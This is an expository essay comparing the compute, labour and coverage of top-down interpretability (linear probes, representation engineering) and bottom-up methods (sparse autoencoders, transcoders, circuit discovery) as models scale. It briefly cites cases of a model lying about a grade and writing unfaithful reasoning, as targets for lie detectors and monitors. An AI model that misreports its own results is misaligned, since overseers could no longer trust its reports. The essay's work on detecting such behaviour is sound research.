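# What top-down and bottom-up interpretability cost as models grow, and what the cheaper results can guarantee

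## What the two programs do and what is meant by their cost

Interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from the numbers inside it. Work on language models has split into two programs. In top-down interpretability, a researcher starts with an existing human concept, such as honesty or harm, and looks for how the network represents it. In bottom-up interpretability, the researcher starts with the network's small parts, works out what each one does, and tries to build an explanation of behaviour from them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes bottom-up work as finding roles for given components and top-down work as finding components for given roles. The top-down route usually seems to take far fewer resources. Whether that is only because it achieves less depends on what each method does and what people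 mean by cost.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer adds something to them. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. It corresponds to a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction in that space is also a vector. The dot product of the activation and the direction, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, measures how far the activation extends along that direction.

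Most methods in both programs rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model encodes a concept as a direction, so that more of the concept means a larger dot product between the model's activations and that direction. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, separate a weak version (some concepts are encoded this way) from a strong one (all of them are) and find much better support for the weak one. A researcher looking for an honesty direction therefore has good reason to hope to find one, but it may not exist.

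### Reading a chosen concept

The simplest tool for checking whether a model is being dishonest is a linear probe. A researcher gathers passages in which the model lies and passages in which it doesn't, labels them, runs the model on each, and saves the activation *h* at some layer. She then fits a weight vector *w* and an offset *b* so that *w·h + b* is positive on the dishonest passages and negative on the others. Fitting the probe doesn't change the model. After that, checking a new token takes one dot product.

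Contrastive reading finds a direction by comparing opposed prompts. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, the founding paper of the top-down program, described it in three steps. First the researcher designs stimuli that differ in the concept and in as little else as possible. For honesty, the team took true statements and placed each one after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person or a dishonest one. Next she runs the model on these texts and collects the activations. Finally she fits a linear model to them, and with labels in hand the plainest choice is the difference in means:

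*v* = mean(*h*⁺) − mean(*h*⁻)

Here *h*⁺ stands for the activations under the honest instruction and *h*⁻ for those under the dishonest one. Whatever the two sets share, such as topic and grammar, roughly cancels, and the remaining difference points from dishonesty towards honesty. A new activation *h* gets the score *h·v*. Instead of subtracting means, Zou and colleagues mostly used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the differences between paired activations vary most. This method needs labels only for secondary steps, such as deciding which end of the direction is the honest one. Between 5 and 128 stimuli or pairs were usually enough.

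The honesty vector distinguished the two instructions on more than 90% of held-out examples. This tested whether the model was following an instruction to pretend, but a model that lies for some other reason may have different internal activity. So the team also built a lie detector, which adds up the negated honesty scores across the middle 20 layers at each token, and tried it where the model had a motive to lie but no instruction to do so. The detector responded when a model that had earned a D- claimed a B+. It also responded to phrases in which the model was only considering the consequences of lying, and to hallucinations, where a model states falsehoods without any sign of intent. The team demonstrated the detector on a few scenarios and left a full evaluation for later.

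### Taking the network apart

A bottom-up researcher wants to know what the model computed to produce the lie. Single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. This works as long as few features are active at once. Researchers try to recover these directions with dictionary learning, and the standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE).

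An SAE is a small network with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation *h* into a list *f* of feature strengths, much longer than *h* and almost all zeros. The decoder adds the corresponding directions back together to make a copy *ĥ*:

*f* = ReLU(*E h + b*)

*ĥ* = *D f + c*

*E* and *D* are matrices, *b* and *c* are offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of *D* is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts all of these to make the following loss small on average over a very large set of activations:

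loss = ‖*h − ĥ*‖² + λ Σ *fᵢ*

The squared term penalizes a poor copy, the sum penalizes activity in many features at once, and λ sets their relative weight. In practice the columns of *D* have a fixed length, because otherwise *f* could shrink while *D* grew and the penalty on the sum would have no effect. Training uses no labels. Afterwards, a person or another language model names each feature by reading the texts on which it is most active and guessing what they have in common.

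An SAE describes the model's state at one point but not how the model computed it. A transcoder comes closer to describing the computation. It has the same sparse encoder and decoder, but it learns to predict a layer's output from its input, so it can replace the layer. A cross-layer transcoder also writes to all later layers.

A circuit is a set of components and connections that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. In the usual procedure, as Sharkey and colleagues describe it, researchers choose a task and a dataset, then draw the model as a graph whose nodes may be whole layers, attention heads (the parts that move information between tokens) or dictionary features. They intervene to see which nodes and edges matter for the task, work out by repeated experiment what each remaining part does, and test the result against the full model. The typical intervention is activation patching.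 For example, researchers run the model on "the capital of France is", replace one component's activation with the value it had on "the capital of Italy is", and check whether the answer moves from Paris towards Rome. Each test takes another run of the model. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) points out that with one intervention per candidate edge, the computation required grows with the number of components.

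An attribution graph is narrower in scope and more detailed, mapping which features influenced one another and the output for a single prompt. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says the graph can trace "the chain of intermediate steps" between a prompt and its response (quoted in Willison, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*). The graph is a hypothesis, which researchers test by suppressing or swapping the relevant features in the original model and checking whether the downstream effects match the graph.

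### The founding claim and the reply

Zou and colleagues argued for the top-down approach partly because finding circuits takes "considerable manual effort", which limits the bottom-up approach. The bottom-up program, usually called mechanistic interpretability, hopes in the long run to understand networks well enough to make them safer. In their view, many aspects of that goal "can be addressed today" by working with representations. Separately, they doubted that circuits could fully explain a network even in principle, because some networks keep working after entire layers are removed, which is hard to reconcile with an explanation built purely from specific connections. Their point about manual effort dates from 2023, when people traced most circuits by hand. Software has since taken over part of the search, but it mostly picks out the relevant subgraph, and people still have to work out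 what the parts do.

Proponents of the bottom-up program reply that reading a chosen concept from a model doesn't explain the model's computation. A probe can detect information that the model contains but never uses, so Sharkey and colleagues would treat a probe's result as a hypothesis until an intervention confirms it. Probes also don't help with concepts that nobody has thought of. Their example is a small network that learned to do modular addition (clock arithmetic) using a Fourier transform. Researchers understood this strategy only in retrospect, so probably no one would have built a probe for it in advance.

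Some of the best evidence for this reply comes from top-down work. Zou and colleagues compared ways of fitting a direction for utility (roughly, how happy a scenario is). Logistic regression, an ordinary linear probe, predicted the labels best, but pushing the model's activations along its direction barely changed what the model wrote. The difference in means also predicted well, and pushing along that direction did change the output, while removing it hurt the model's accuracy. In the honesty experiments, adding the vector turned lies into true statements and subtracting it did the reverse. So contrastive reading can get beyond correlation when researchers also intervene on the activations. Even then, they learn only that the direction matters to the output, not what put the model into that state or how the state shaped the answer.

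Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) argue in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* that bottom-up work, which its advocates present as a way to study models "without a priori theories", still requires someone to choose which components to examine, at what level of detail, and on which behaviours. They add that such studies begin with small networks and easy problems, and that most assume, without any guarantee, that the methods will work on large networks.

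### Four quantities that go by the name of cost

The complaint about manual effort concerns people's time. Sharkey and colleagues make a different complaint about dictionaries, which concerns computation. A researcher has to train a small network for every layer she wants to interpret, and that network typically has more parameters than the layer does. Both are complaints about cost, but a method that needs little of people's time can need a lot of computation, and vice versa.

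Compute is the arithmetic, measured in FLOPs, needed to run the model to collect activations, train any dictionary, and apply the result. Researcher hours go into designing prompts, interpreting features and testing hypotheses. Labelled data means examples for which somebody knows the right answer. Building a good dataset for even one concept can take many researcher hours, so the two categories overlap, but labelled data is counted separately because for some concepts it may be impossible to determine the right answer, however long researchers work.

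Coverage is the share of the model's concepts, computations or inputs that an analysis accounts for. Strictly speaking, it is a result of the other three rather than a cost, but a cost figure means little without it. A coverage figure also needs to say what it is a share of. A circuit can approximate a model's average behaviour on a task well and still be a poor guide to any single example. How much coverage is needed depends on the purpose. A monitor for one kind of behaviour can cover only a narrow slice of the model, but a claim to have listed everything dangerous in the model needs much broader coverage.

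For the dishonesty question, contrastive reading with 128 pairs of prompts takes 256 short runs of the model and a trivial calculation. The researcher spends her time wording the prompts and, if she is careful, checking that the score tracks lying and not just talk about lying. The labels take almost no work because the instruction in each prompt supplies them, but they record what she told the model to do, not whether it deceived anyone. The method gives her a score for one concept at every token of any text she chooses, but it doesn't explain why a score is high.

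With an SAE, she has to do most of the work before she can ask her question. An SAE with *n* features stores about 2*n* vectors of activation length, while a probe stores one. Training the SAE takes no labels, but it does take activations from a great deal of text. Then she has to search the dictionary for features related to deception, and there may be no good one. According to Sharkey and colleagues, the small set of features that a user hopes for is missing more often than not. They cite SAEs that had learned from ordinary training text and generally lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs that had learned from chats did have them. If she finds good features, she gets a reading much like the probe's, plus a dictionary that may be useful for other questions.

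An attribution graph requires the dictionary and then hours of work on each prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, ht0324's review of an Anthropic study with the same title, lists the faithfulness of the model's written reasoning among the study's case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku. This is close to the dishonesty question. A good graph could show that the steps the model wrote down were not the ones that led to its answer, which is much more than a high probe score shows. But each graph would show this for only one prompt.

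### Where the programs overlap

The two programs overlap in practice. Every circuit study begins with a person choosing a task in terms of human concepts, so the bottom-up procedure has a top-down first step. Similarly, a researcher who searches an SAE for a deception feature is using a bottom-up tool to look for a concept she chose beforehand. Bottom-up methods are also applied to top-down tools. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) sets out a circuit-tracing framework for linear probes, in which the attribution targets a concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, covers probes and representation engineering alongside SAEs and circuits, and notes that non-mechanistic methods can help with mechanistic analysis.

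The labels also vary between papers. *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026) uses "top-down" for representation engineering and "bottom-up" for circuits, as Zou and colleagues did. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses both terms for approaches within mechanistic interpretability. A top-down researcher proposes candidate algorithms and tries to align them with the network, while a bottom-up researcher isolates a circuit and then interprets it. The same paper cites a finding that neither approach leads to a unique answer, since several algorithms can fit one circuit and several circuits can fit one algorithm. An explanation that took more work to produce is therefore not necessarily the right one. When a study mixes methods, asking whether the researcher fixed the concept or the parts in advance is usually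 more helpful than asking which program she belongs to.

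## Counting operations: how compute grows with model size

Nearly all the arithmetic in a language model consists of multiplying vectors by matrices of weights, so the compute needed to run a model can be estimated from its number of parameters. For each token, each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition. A model with *P* parameters therefore needs about 2*P* FLOP per token for a forward pass, the run from text to prediction. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how a change in each parameter would change the loss. The backward pass needs two matrix products for each one in the forward pass, so it takes about 4*P* FLOP per token, which brings the total for training to about 6*P*.

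*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives these approximations along with a correction for attention, which compares each token with the others in its context. The correction is small for short texts and equals 2*P* when the context has about 12 times as many tokens as an activation vector has numbers. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) adds a correction for the vocabulary and shows that, for a given context and vocabulary, both corrections shrink relative to 2*P* as models grow.

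### A model with eight billion parameters

Take a model with *P* = 8 billion, activations of length *d* = 4,096 and 32 layers, roughly the shape of Meta's open model Llama-3.1 8B. A researcher wants to fit a probe on 1,000 contrast pairs, each made of two 100-token texts. Running the model on them costs

2,000 texts × 100 tokens × 2 × 8 × 10⁹ ≈ 3.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP.

At 100 tokens the attention correction is under 0.2%. Fitting the probe with even a thousand passes of logistic regression over all 200,000 activations would take about a thousandth as much compute as running the model. The same runs produce activations at every layer, so she can fit 32 probes with little more compute than one requires.

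Now suppose she trains an SAE with *m* = 131,072 features on one layer. The encoder and decoder have *dm* weights each, about 1.07 billion in total, so training costs 6 × 2*dm* ≈ 6.4 × 10⁹ FLOP per token. She also has to run the model to get the activations, at 1.6 × 10¹⁰ per token. For 4 billion tokens the total is

4 × 10⁹ × (1.6 × 10¹⁰ + 6.4 × 10⁹) ≈ 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP,

or some 28,000 times the cost of the probe. On a chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the probe would take eight seconds and the SAE two and a half days. Most of this gap comes from the amount of text. The SAE sees 20,000 times as many tokens, and training it adds only 40% to the cost of running the model on them.

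SAEs on all 32 layers take about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in total, with all the dictionaries sharing one set of forward passes. This is ten times the compute for one layer and about 280,000 times the compute for the probes. Training the dictionaries now accounts for more than 90% of the total.

These figures assume that she runs the whole model even when she needs only a middle layer, that she does all the SAE's arithmetic, and that the first training run succeeds. Stopping at the layer she needs would save compute on both sides. Trying several learning rates or sparsity levels would add mostly to the SAE's side.

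Storing the activations can also be a problem. At two bytes per number, each activation takes 8 KiB, so 4 billion of them take about 33 terabytes for one layer and over a petabyte for 32 layers. The probe's activations take 1.6 gigabytes. Researchers can avoid storing activations by training the SAE while the model runs, but then they have to rerun the model for each new dictionary.

Using the finished tools also takes compute. Scoring a token with a probe takes about 8,000 FLOP, which is negligible next to the forward pass. Running the SAE's encoder takes about 10⁹ FLOP, or 7% of a forward pass, and running encoders on all 32 layers takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass itself.

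### How far engineering can narrow the gap

Most features are inactive on any given token, so much of the SAE's arithmetic is multiplication by zero. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used a TopK SAE, which keeps the *k* largest features for each token and sets the rest to zero. A training step involves six large matrix products. In five of them, software called sparse kernels can skip the inactive features. The encoder's forward product must be computed in full, because finding the largest features requires computing all of them. The compute for a training step can therefore fall by a factor approaching six.

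*Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a matching formula for the forward pass alone, *d*(*m* + *k*), counting a multiplication and an addition as one operation. With *k* = 32 the decoder's share is tiny, so further savings have to come from the encoder, which the paper proposes building from smaller factors. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) splits the dictionary into blocks called experts and sends each activation to one of them. On the small model GPT-2, the switch SAE often reached the same reconstruction error as an ordinary TopK SAE with about a tenth of the compute, but it did worse when both had the same number of features.

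None of this reduces the compute needed for forward passes, which is the larger part of the total for a single layer. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, reduced the number of forward passes by reusing activations. They kept the total amount of SAE training fixed and varied how many different activations it used. As that number grew, explained variance rose quickly and then levelled off, so training repeatedly on a smaller stored set gave nearly the same result as using fresh activations throughout. For a 128k-feature dictionary trained on 1.28 billion tokens from Llama-3.1 8B, an eighth of the activations was enough.

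If the same fraction is enough in the worked example, storage falls to about 4 terabytes. Replay and ideal sparse kernels together would reduce the SAE's compute to about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a little under 4,000 times the probe's. This estimate is optimistic because Koriagin and colleagues didn't measure running time and used single training runs for their main results.

The encoder estimates all the feature strengths in one pass instead of searching for the best strengths for each activation. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested how much accuracy this shortcut loses. On synthetic data with a known dictionary of about 3,000 features, the strengths from a standard SAE had a correlation of 0.83 with the true ones. Searching for the strengths with the same learned dictionary raised this to 0.98. With 12,000 features, the search barely helped because the SAE had learned the wrong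 dictionary.

They then used the search throughout training, with some further changes. On real vision and language models, separate training runs agreed with each other more closely than runs of six kinds of SAE did on average, by 18% for the dictionaries and 36% for the strengths. But each step of the search multiplies by the whole dictionary, so dozens of steps take dozens of times as much compute as the encoder's one pass. Here too, the method that uses less compute gives a less reliable result, though both methods are bottom-up.

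### Why the ratio need not grow with the model

An eight-billion-parameter model is small by current standards, so the more important question is what happens to the ratio as models grow. *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) states the usual approximation for a transformer with *L* layers,

*P* ≈ 12*Ld*².

It leaves out the vocabulary tables and assumes that the feed-forward part of each layer is 4*d* wide. Let *m* = *Ed*, where *E* is the expansion factor (a number here, not the encoder matrix). In the example *E* is 32. Each SAE holds 2*dm* = 2*Ed*² weights, so dictionaries on every layer hold

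2*ELd*² = (*E*/6)*P*

parameters. A dictionary is larger than the layer it describes whenever *E* is more than 6. Training all of them costs six times their parameter count, or *EP* per token, and the forward pass adds 2*P*. If the dictionaries train on *T* tokens and the probe needs *t*, the ratio of their costs is

(*E* + 2)*PT* / 2*Pt* = (*E* + 2)*T* / 2*t*.

With the example's numbers, the formula gives 340,000, somewhat above the earlier 280,000, because 12*Ld*² accounts for only 6.4 billion of the model's 8 billion parameters. Model size cancels out of the ratio because both methods need a hundred times more compute on a model a hundred times larger, provided *E*, *T* and *t* stay the same. For an SAE on a single layer, the ratio falls slightly as models get deeper, because the forward pass grows with the number of layers and the SAE doesn't.

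So if dictionaries scale worse than probes, it must be because larger models need a larger *E* or *T*. There is some evidence that they do. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens an SAE needs before it stops improving grows as about *m*^0.6 for GPT-2 small and *m*^0.65 for GPT-4. For GPT-4, SAE training compute then grows as about *m*^1.65, so training ten times as many features takes about 45 times as much compute.

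This matters even at a fixed expansion factor, because *m* grows with *d*. A model a hundred times larger with the same proportions has activations about 4.6 times as long, so it needs 4.6 times as many features per layer and about 2.7 times as many tokens. The ratio to probing therefore also rises about 2.7-fold. That is modest for a hundredfold increase in size, but it may be an underestimate. Gao and colleagues got the exponents by varying the dictionary on a given model, and their fits for GPT-4 were noisy. They also expect the trend to break, since each feature would otherwise get a training signal from fewer and fewer tokens. If tokens had to grow in proportion to features, the ratio would rise 4.6-fold.

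It is less clear whether *E* has to rise. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on a series of models built like GPT-4 and found that, with *k* fixed, larger models needed more features for the same reconstruction error. Adding features also reduced error more slowly in the larger models, so the number of extra features they need grows as the target error falls. Similarly, Koriagin and colleagues found that, with 32k features, explained variance levelled off at 0.80 on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and at 0.74 on the 8-billion one. Both results show only that *m* has to grow. The ratio rises through *E* only if *m* has to grow faster than *d*, and neither group reports a figure for that. Keeping *E* fixed prevents it from raising the ratio, but the resulting dictionary may capture less of the larger model.

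The argument also assumes that *t* stays the same, meaning that a larger model doesn't need more contrast pairs.

### Dictionaries that span layers

Cross-layer transcoders are an exception because each feature writes to its own layer and every later one. A model with *L* layers therefore needs *L*(*L* + 1)/2 sets of decoder weights. For 32 layers that is 528 sets, compared with 32 for separate transcoders. At 131,072 features per layer, the encoders and decoders together hold about 300 billion parameters, nearly 40 times as many as the model. Training them in full on 4 billion tokens would take about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP. At a fixed expansion factor, the decoders hold about (*EL*/24)*P* parameters, so the ratio to probing grows in proportion to the model's depth.

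Sparse kernels remove most of the extra arithmetic because they apply decoder weights only for active features. With 32 features active per layer, applying the 528 sets of decoder weights takes far less compute than running the encoders. Decoder compute still grows quadratically with the number of layers, but it would exceed encoder compute only in a model with about 8,000 layers. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) report that compute for *Gemma Scope 2*, a set of dictionaries for Google's open Gemma 3 models, grew roughly linearly with the number of layers once they used such kernels.

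However, the kernels don't reduce the number of parameters, and the team had to split the decoders across many chips. To save training time, they initialized the multi-layer dictionaries from trained single-layer ones. They trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. They say full sets of SAEs take more resources than probes or steering vectors (directions that researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour).

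### Searching for circuits

ACDC, an algorithm from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), automates activation patching. It works backwards from the output, replacing the value each connection carries with its value on a corrupted prompt. If this changes the model's output by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC deletes the connection. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) points out that this takes a separate forward pass for every connection.

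A model with *L* layers, each with *H* attention heads and one feed-forward block, has *L*(*H* + 1) components. Almost any component can send information to any later one, so the number of connections is about half the square of the number of components. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) lists the counts for five models in the Pythia series. The smallest, with 70 million parameters, has 1,324 connections, and the 410-million model has 80,581. The 1-billion model has only 10,009 because it has fewer layers and heads than the 410-million model. If models keep the same proportions and head size as they grow, the number of connections grows as *P*^(4/3), where *P* is the number of parameters. The compute for each pass also grows in proportion to *P*, so testing every connection separately takes about 200 times as much compute in a model ten times larger.

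Gradient methods avoid testing connections one at a time. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, describe the basic version, attribution patching, which estimates the effect of replacing a component's activation *a* as

(*a*_corrupted − *a*_clean) · *g*.

Here *g* is the gradient, which records how fast the output measure changes as each number in *a* changes. Two forward passes give the activations for every component, and one backward pass gives every gradient. The method then approximates the model's response as linear. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) applies this method to connections in edge attribution patching (EAP), which scores all the connections, sorts them, and keeps the top ones.

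The table compares compute requirements for the eight-billion-parameter model, assuming 32 heads per layer and 100 pairs of 100-token prompts. A backward pass counts as two forward passes.

| Method | What it tests | Passes per prompt pair | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | each connection in turn | about 540,000 | 9 × 10¹⁹ |
| EAP | all connections at once, approximately | 4 | 6 × 10¹⁴ |
| AtP\* | all components at once, with corrections | about 70 | 1 × 10¹⁶ |

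One ACDC search for one task takes as much compute as training the SAE, while EAP takes less than the probe. The early stages of a circuit study can therefore take as little compute as top-down work, if EAP's approximation holds.

It fails in some known ways. EAP gives no information when the gradient is zero, which rules out the measure ACDC normally uses. That measure is the divergence between the original and patched outputs, and it is at its minimum when nothing has been patched. Kramár and colleagues found two further problems that make important components look unimportant. When a head's attention is saturated (for example, almost all on one token), small changes have no effect but a large one might, and the gradient reflects only small changes. A component's direct and indirect effects can also nearly cancel, so that a slight error in either hides a real effect.

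AtP\* is a corrected version of attribution patching. It recomputes the attention weights, which takes less compute than two extra forward passes, and repeats the backward pass once per layer with that layer's gradient set to zero. On Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, it found the most important components with far less compute than patching each one. It saves the most compute when the components are small, because there are more of them to patch. With a 1,024-token prompt, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token position to patch.

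Researchers can catch components that AtP\* wrongly ranks high by patching the top-ranked ones individually, at one pass each. Components it wrongly ranks low are harder to catch, and Kramár and colleagues say there is no guarantee against missing them. They instead patch random groups of the remaining components to get a statistical upper bound on the effect of anything missed. A tighter bound takes more passes.

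Studies disagree about how much accuracy the faster methods lose. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) found that ACDC often took hours per circuit and was no better than faster methods at recovering circuits that people had traced by hand. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) warns that EAP can miss interactions between components. Makou and colleagues tested EAP-IG, a refinement of EAP, on a task that required the model to copy a sequence of words. In models with more than 160 million parameters, EAP-IG circuits kept only 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size kept 79–99%. They say that scoring connections independently can leave a set of connections that don't link together.

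The type of test probably explains part of the disagreement. A method can find most of the connections in a known circuit and still miss one that the circuit can't work without. Makou and colleagues kept only the exact connections in each circuit, while many studies keep every outgoing connection from the circuit's components. Makou and colleagues found that keeping these extra connections raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. But they also cite a benchmark on which a version of EAP-IG had the best average score, so their result may not carry over to other tasks.

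The more faithful search took a lot of compute even on small models. Makou and colleagues needed about 736 GPU-hours to extract 75 circuits from models with at most 1.4 billion parameters. Repeated runs on the same kind of input produced circuits with different connections that performed the same function, so they recommend running the search several times and keeping the connections that appear in most runs, which multiplies the compute needed.

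## What large feature dictionaries have cost and how much they covered

The dictionary in the worked example had 131,072 features. OpenAI and Anthropic have trained dictionaries more than a hundred times that size on commercial models, and Google has trained smaller ones at every layer of its open models. Their records include actual costs and some measure of what the dictionaries missed.

### One layer of a commercial model

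Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4. They used activations from 40 billion tokens at one layer, five-sixths of the way through the model. About 7% of the features were dead at the end of training, meaning they hadn't activated on any of 10 million tokens. In test runs without measures to prevent this, up to 90% of features died.

To measure coverage, Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activation at that layer with the dictionary's copy and let the model finish its prediction. The usual score compares the resulting damage with the damage from replacing the activation with zeros. On that scale, the dictionary preserved 98.2% of the model's performance. They thought this score too generous, because zeros damage predictions so badly that even a poor copy scores well. They instead estimated how much compute it would take to train a model that predicts text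 as well as GPT-4 does with the copy in place, and got 10% of GPT-4's training compute. The missing 1.8% therefore corresponds to a tenfold difference in training compute, and it may include some of the abilities that set GPT-4 apart from weaker models.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. All three explained at least 65% of the variance, with fewer than 300 features active per token on average. The dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, of which 2%, 35% and 65% were dead, leaving about 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million live features. The last eightfold increase in size therefore produced a little over four times as many live features.

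Most of Anthropic's dead features were probably training failures, because Gao and colleagues also tested on 10 million tokens and found far fewer dead features. Some of Anthropic's may only have been rare, since a working feature that fires once in 100 million tokens has a 90% chance of not firing in a sample of 10 million.

Anthropic didn't disclose Sonnet's size, so outsiders can't calculate the dictionaries' training compute as a share of Sonnet's. Templeton and colleagues found that training loss fell roughly as a power law in compute. As compute increased, the best number of features grew somewhat faster than the best number of training steps, so the best allocation left fewer training examples per feature.

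Even the live features left out concepts that the models represent. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) cites Templeton and colleagues among the evidence that SAEs completely miss some features that wider SAEs capture. Dictionaries pick up concepts roughly in order of how often they occur in the data, so the missing concepts tend to be rare.

### Every layer of an open model

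To help researchers trace computations across layers, Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs at three places in every layer of Google's open models Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and at a few layers of the 27B model. They trained each SAE on between 4 and 16 billion tokens. The main release has more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features in total, though many of the features probably overlap. Including versions trained at different levels of sparsity, there are more than 2,000 SAEs.

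The Gemma Scope team saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. At four bytes per number, the activations for 8 billion tokens at one place in the 9B model take up about 100 tebibytes. Storing activations for 10 to 100 days cost at most a tenth as much as running the model again to regenerate them once.

Google published two figures for compute. Lieberum and colleagues put it at over 20% of the training compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), the announcement of the release, put it at about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B. The rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token shows whether these agree. By the developers' own figures, GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, and Gemma 2 9B trained on about 8 trillion tokens. The two estimates are then

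0.20 × 6 × 175 × 10⁹ × 300 × 10⁹ ≈ 6.3 × 10²² FLOP

0.15 × 6 × 9 × 10⁹ × 8 × 10¹² ≈ 6.5 × 10²² FLOP.

The two estimates agree closely, especially as the first is a lower bound. The second estimate and Google's own percentage both leave out the compute for a larger model whose predictions Gemma 2 9B learned from. Fitting a probe on 1,000 contrast pairs from the 9B model, as in the earlier example, would take about 3.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, or one eighteen-millionth as much.

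Almost all of this compute went into training the dictionaries. Each activation in the 9B model has 3,584 numbers, so training a dictionary with 131,072 features on 8 billion tokens takes about 4.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. At the speed Lieberum and colleagues report, this takes about a day on eight of Google's TPU v3 chips. Dictionaries of this size were trained at 126 places in the model, with about five levels of sparsity at each place, and they alone account for over 40% of the total compute. Running the 9B model once on 8 billion tokens accounts for about 0.2%. Reusing activations therefore saves a project like this a lot of disk space but very little compute.

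Google DeepMind released the successor, Gemma Scope 2, in December 2025. It covers the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The company reported storing about 110 petabytes of data, nearly five times as much as for the first suite, and training over a trillion parameters. To the company's knowledge, it was the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab. The announcement doesn't include a compute figure, but if each dictionary was trained on about 8 billion tokens, like most in the first suite, training a trillion parameters would have taken around 5 × 10²² FLOP, close to the first suite's total.

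McDougall and colleagues found that the suite's cross-layer transcoders give simpler attribution graphs than its single-layer transcoders, with fewer features accounting for the same share of influence on the output. They trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, so the 4-, 12- and 27-billion-parameter models lack the dictionaries that work best for tracing computations.

| Dictionaries | Where | Features | Published scale | Known gaps |
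|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4, one layer | 16 million | 40 billion tokens | 7% dead; predictions no better than those of a model with a tenth of the compute |
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet, one layer | 34 million in the largest | three dictionaries | 65% dead; up to 35% of variance unexplained |
| Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, all layers; 27B, a few | over 30 million in total | about 6.5 × 10²² FLOP; 20 pebibytes | narrow dictionaries miss features that wider ones find |
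| McDougall and colleagues; Google DeepMind | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B, all layers | up to 1 million per SAE | over 1 trillion parameters; 110 petabytes | cross-layer transcoders only up to 1B |

Coverage also depends on the text. The dictionaries in the first Gemma Scope worked best on formulaic mathematics problems and worst on multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament. Lieberum and colleagues attribute the poor multilingual result to mostly English training data. Reconstruction error was close to zero on the first few tokens of a text and rose quickly after that. Gao and colleagues gave GPT-4 only 64 tokens of context, which they say may be too short to elicit its most interesting behaviour.

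### How far more features and more data can go

Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the share of variance that a GPT-4 dictionary leaves unexplained, given *n* features of which *k* are active on each token:

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln *k* − 0.017 ln *n* − 0.042 ln *k* ln *n*) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln *k*)

The second term doesn't contain *n*, so adding features can't reduce it. For *k* = 32 it is about 0.20, so even an unlimited number of features would leave about a fifth of the variance unexplained. The first term falls from 0.22 with 131,072 features to 0.10 with 16 million. A dictionary 128 times larger therefore reduces the total error only from 0.42 to 0.30, and halving the first term takes about 70 times as many features.

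Koriagin and colleagues fitted a similar formula to 96 training runs on the middle layer of Llama-3.1 8B, this time for the share of variance explained:

EV = 0.760 − 0.328 *D*^−0.486 − 0.440 *N*^−0.477

*D* is the number of features and *N* is the effective number of training activations. The formula matches the reported measurements if *D* is in thousands and *N* is in millions. Repeated activations count for less than new ones in *N*, and for even less as the dictionary grows. However often the SAE trains on the same stored set, that set adds at most about 25 times its size to *N* with 16k features, and about 9 times with 128k.

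Their best dictionary explained 0.7197 of the variance, against a fitted ceiling of 0.760. In the formula, about 0.03 of the shortfall comes from the limited number of features and 0.015 from limited data. Halving the first part takes about four times as many features, and halving the second takes about four times as much data. Even at the ceiling, 24% of the variance would remain unexplained, far more than either part of the shortfall.

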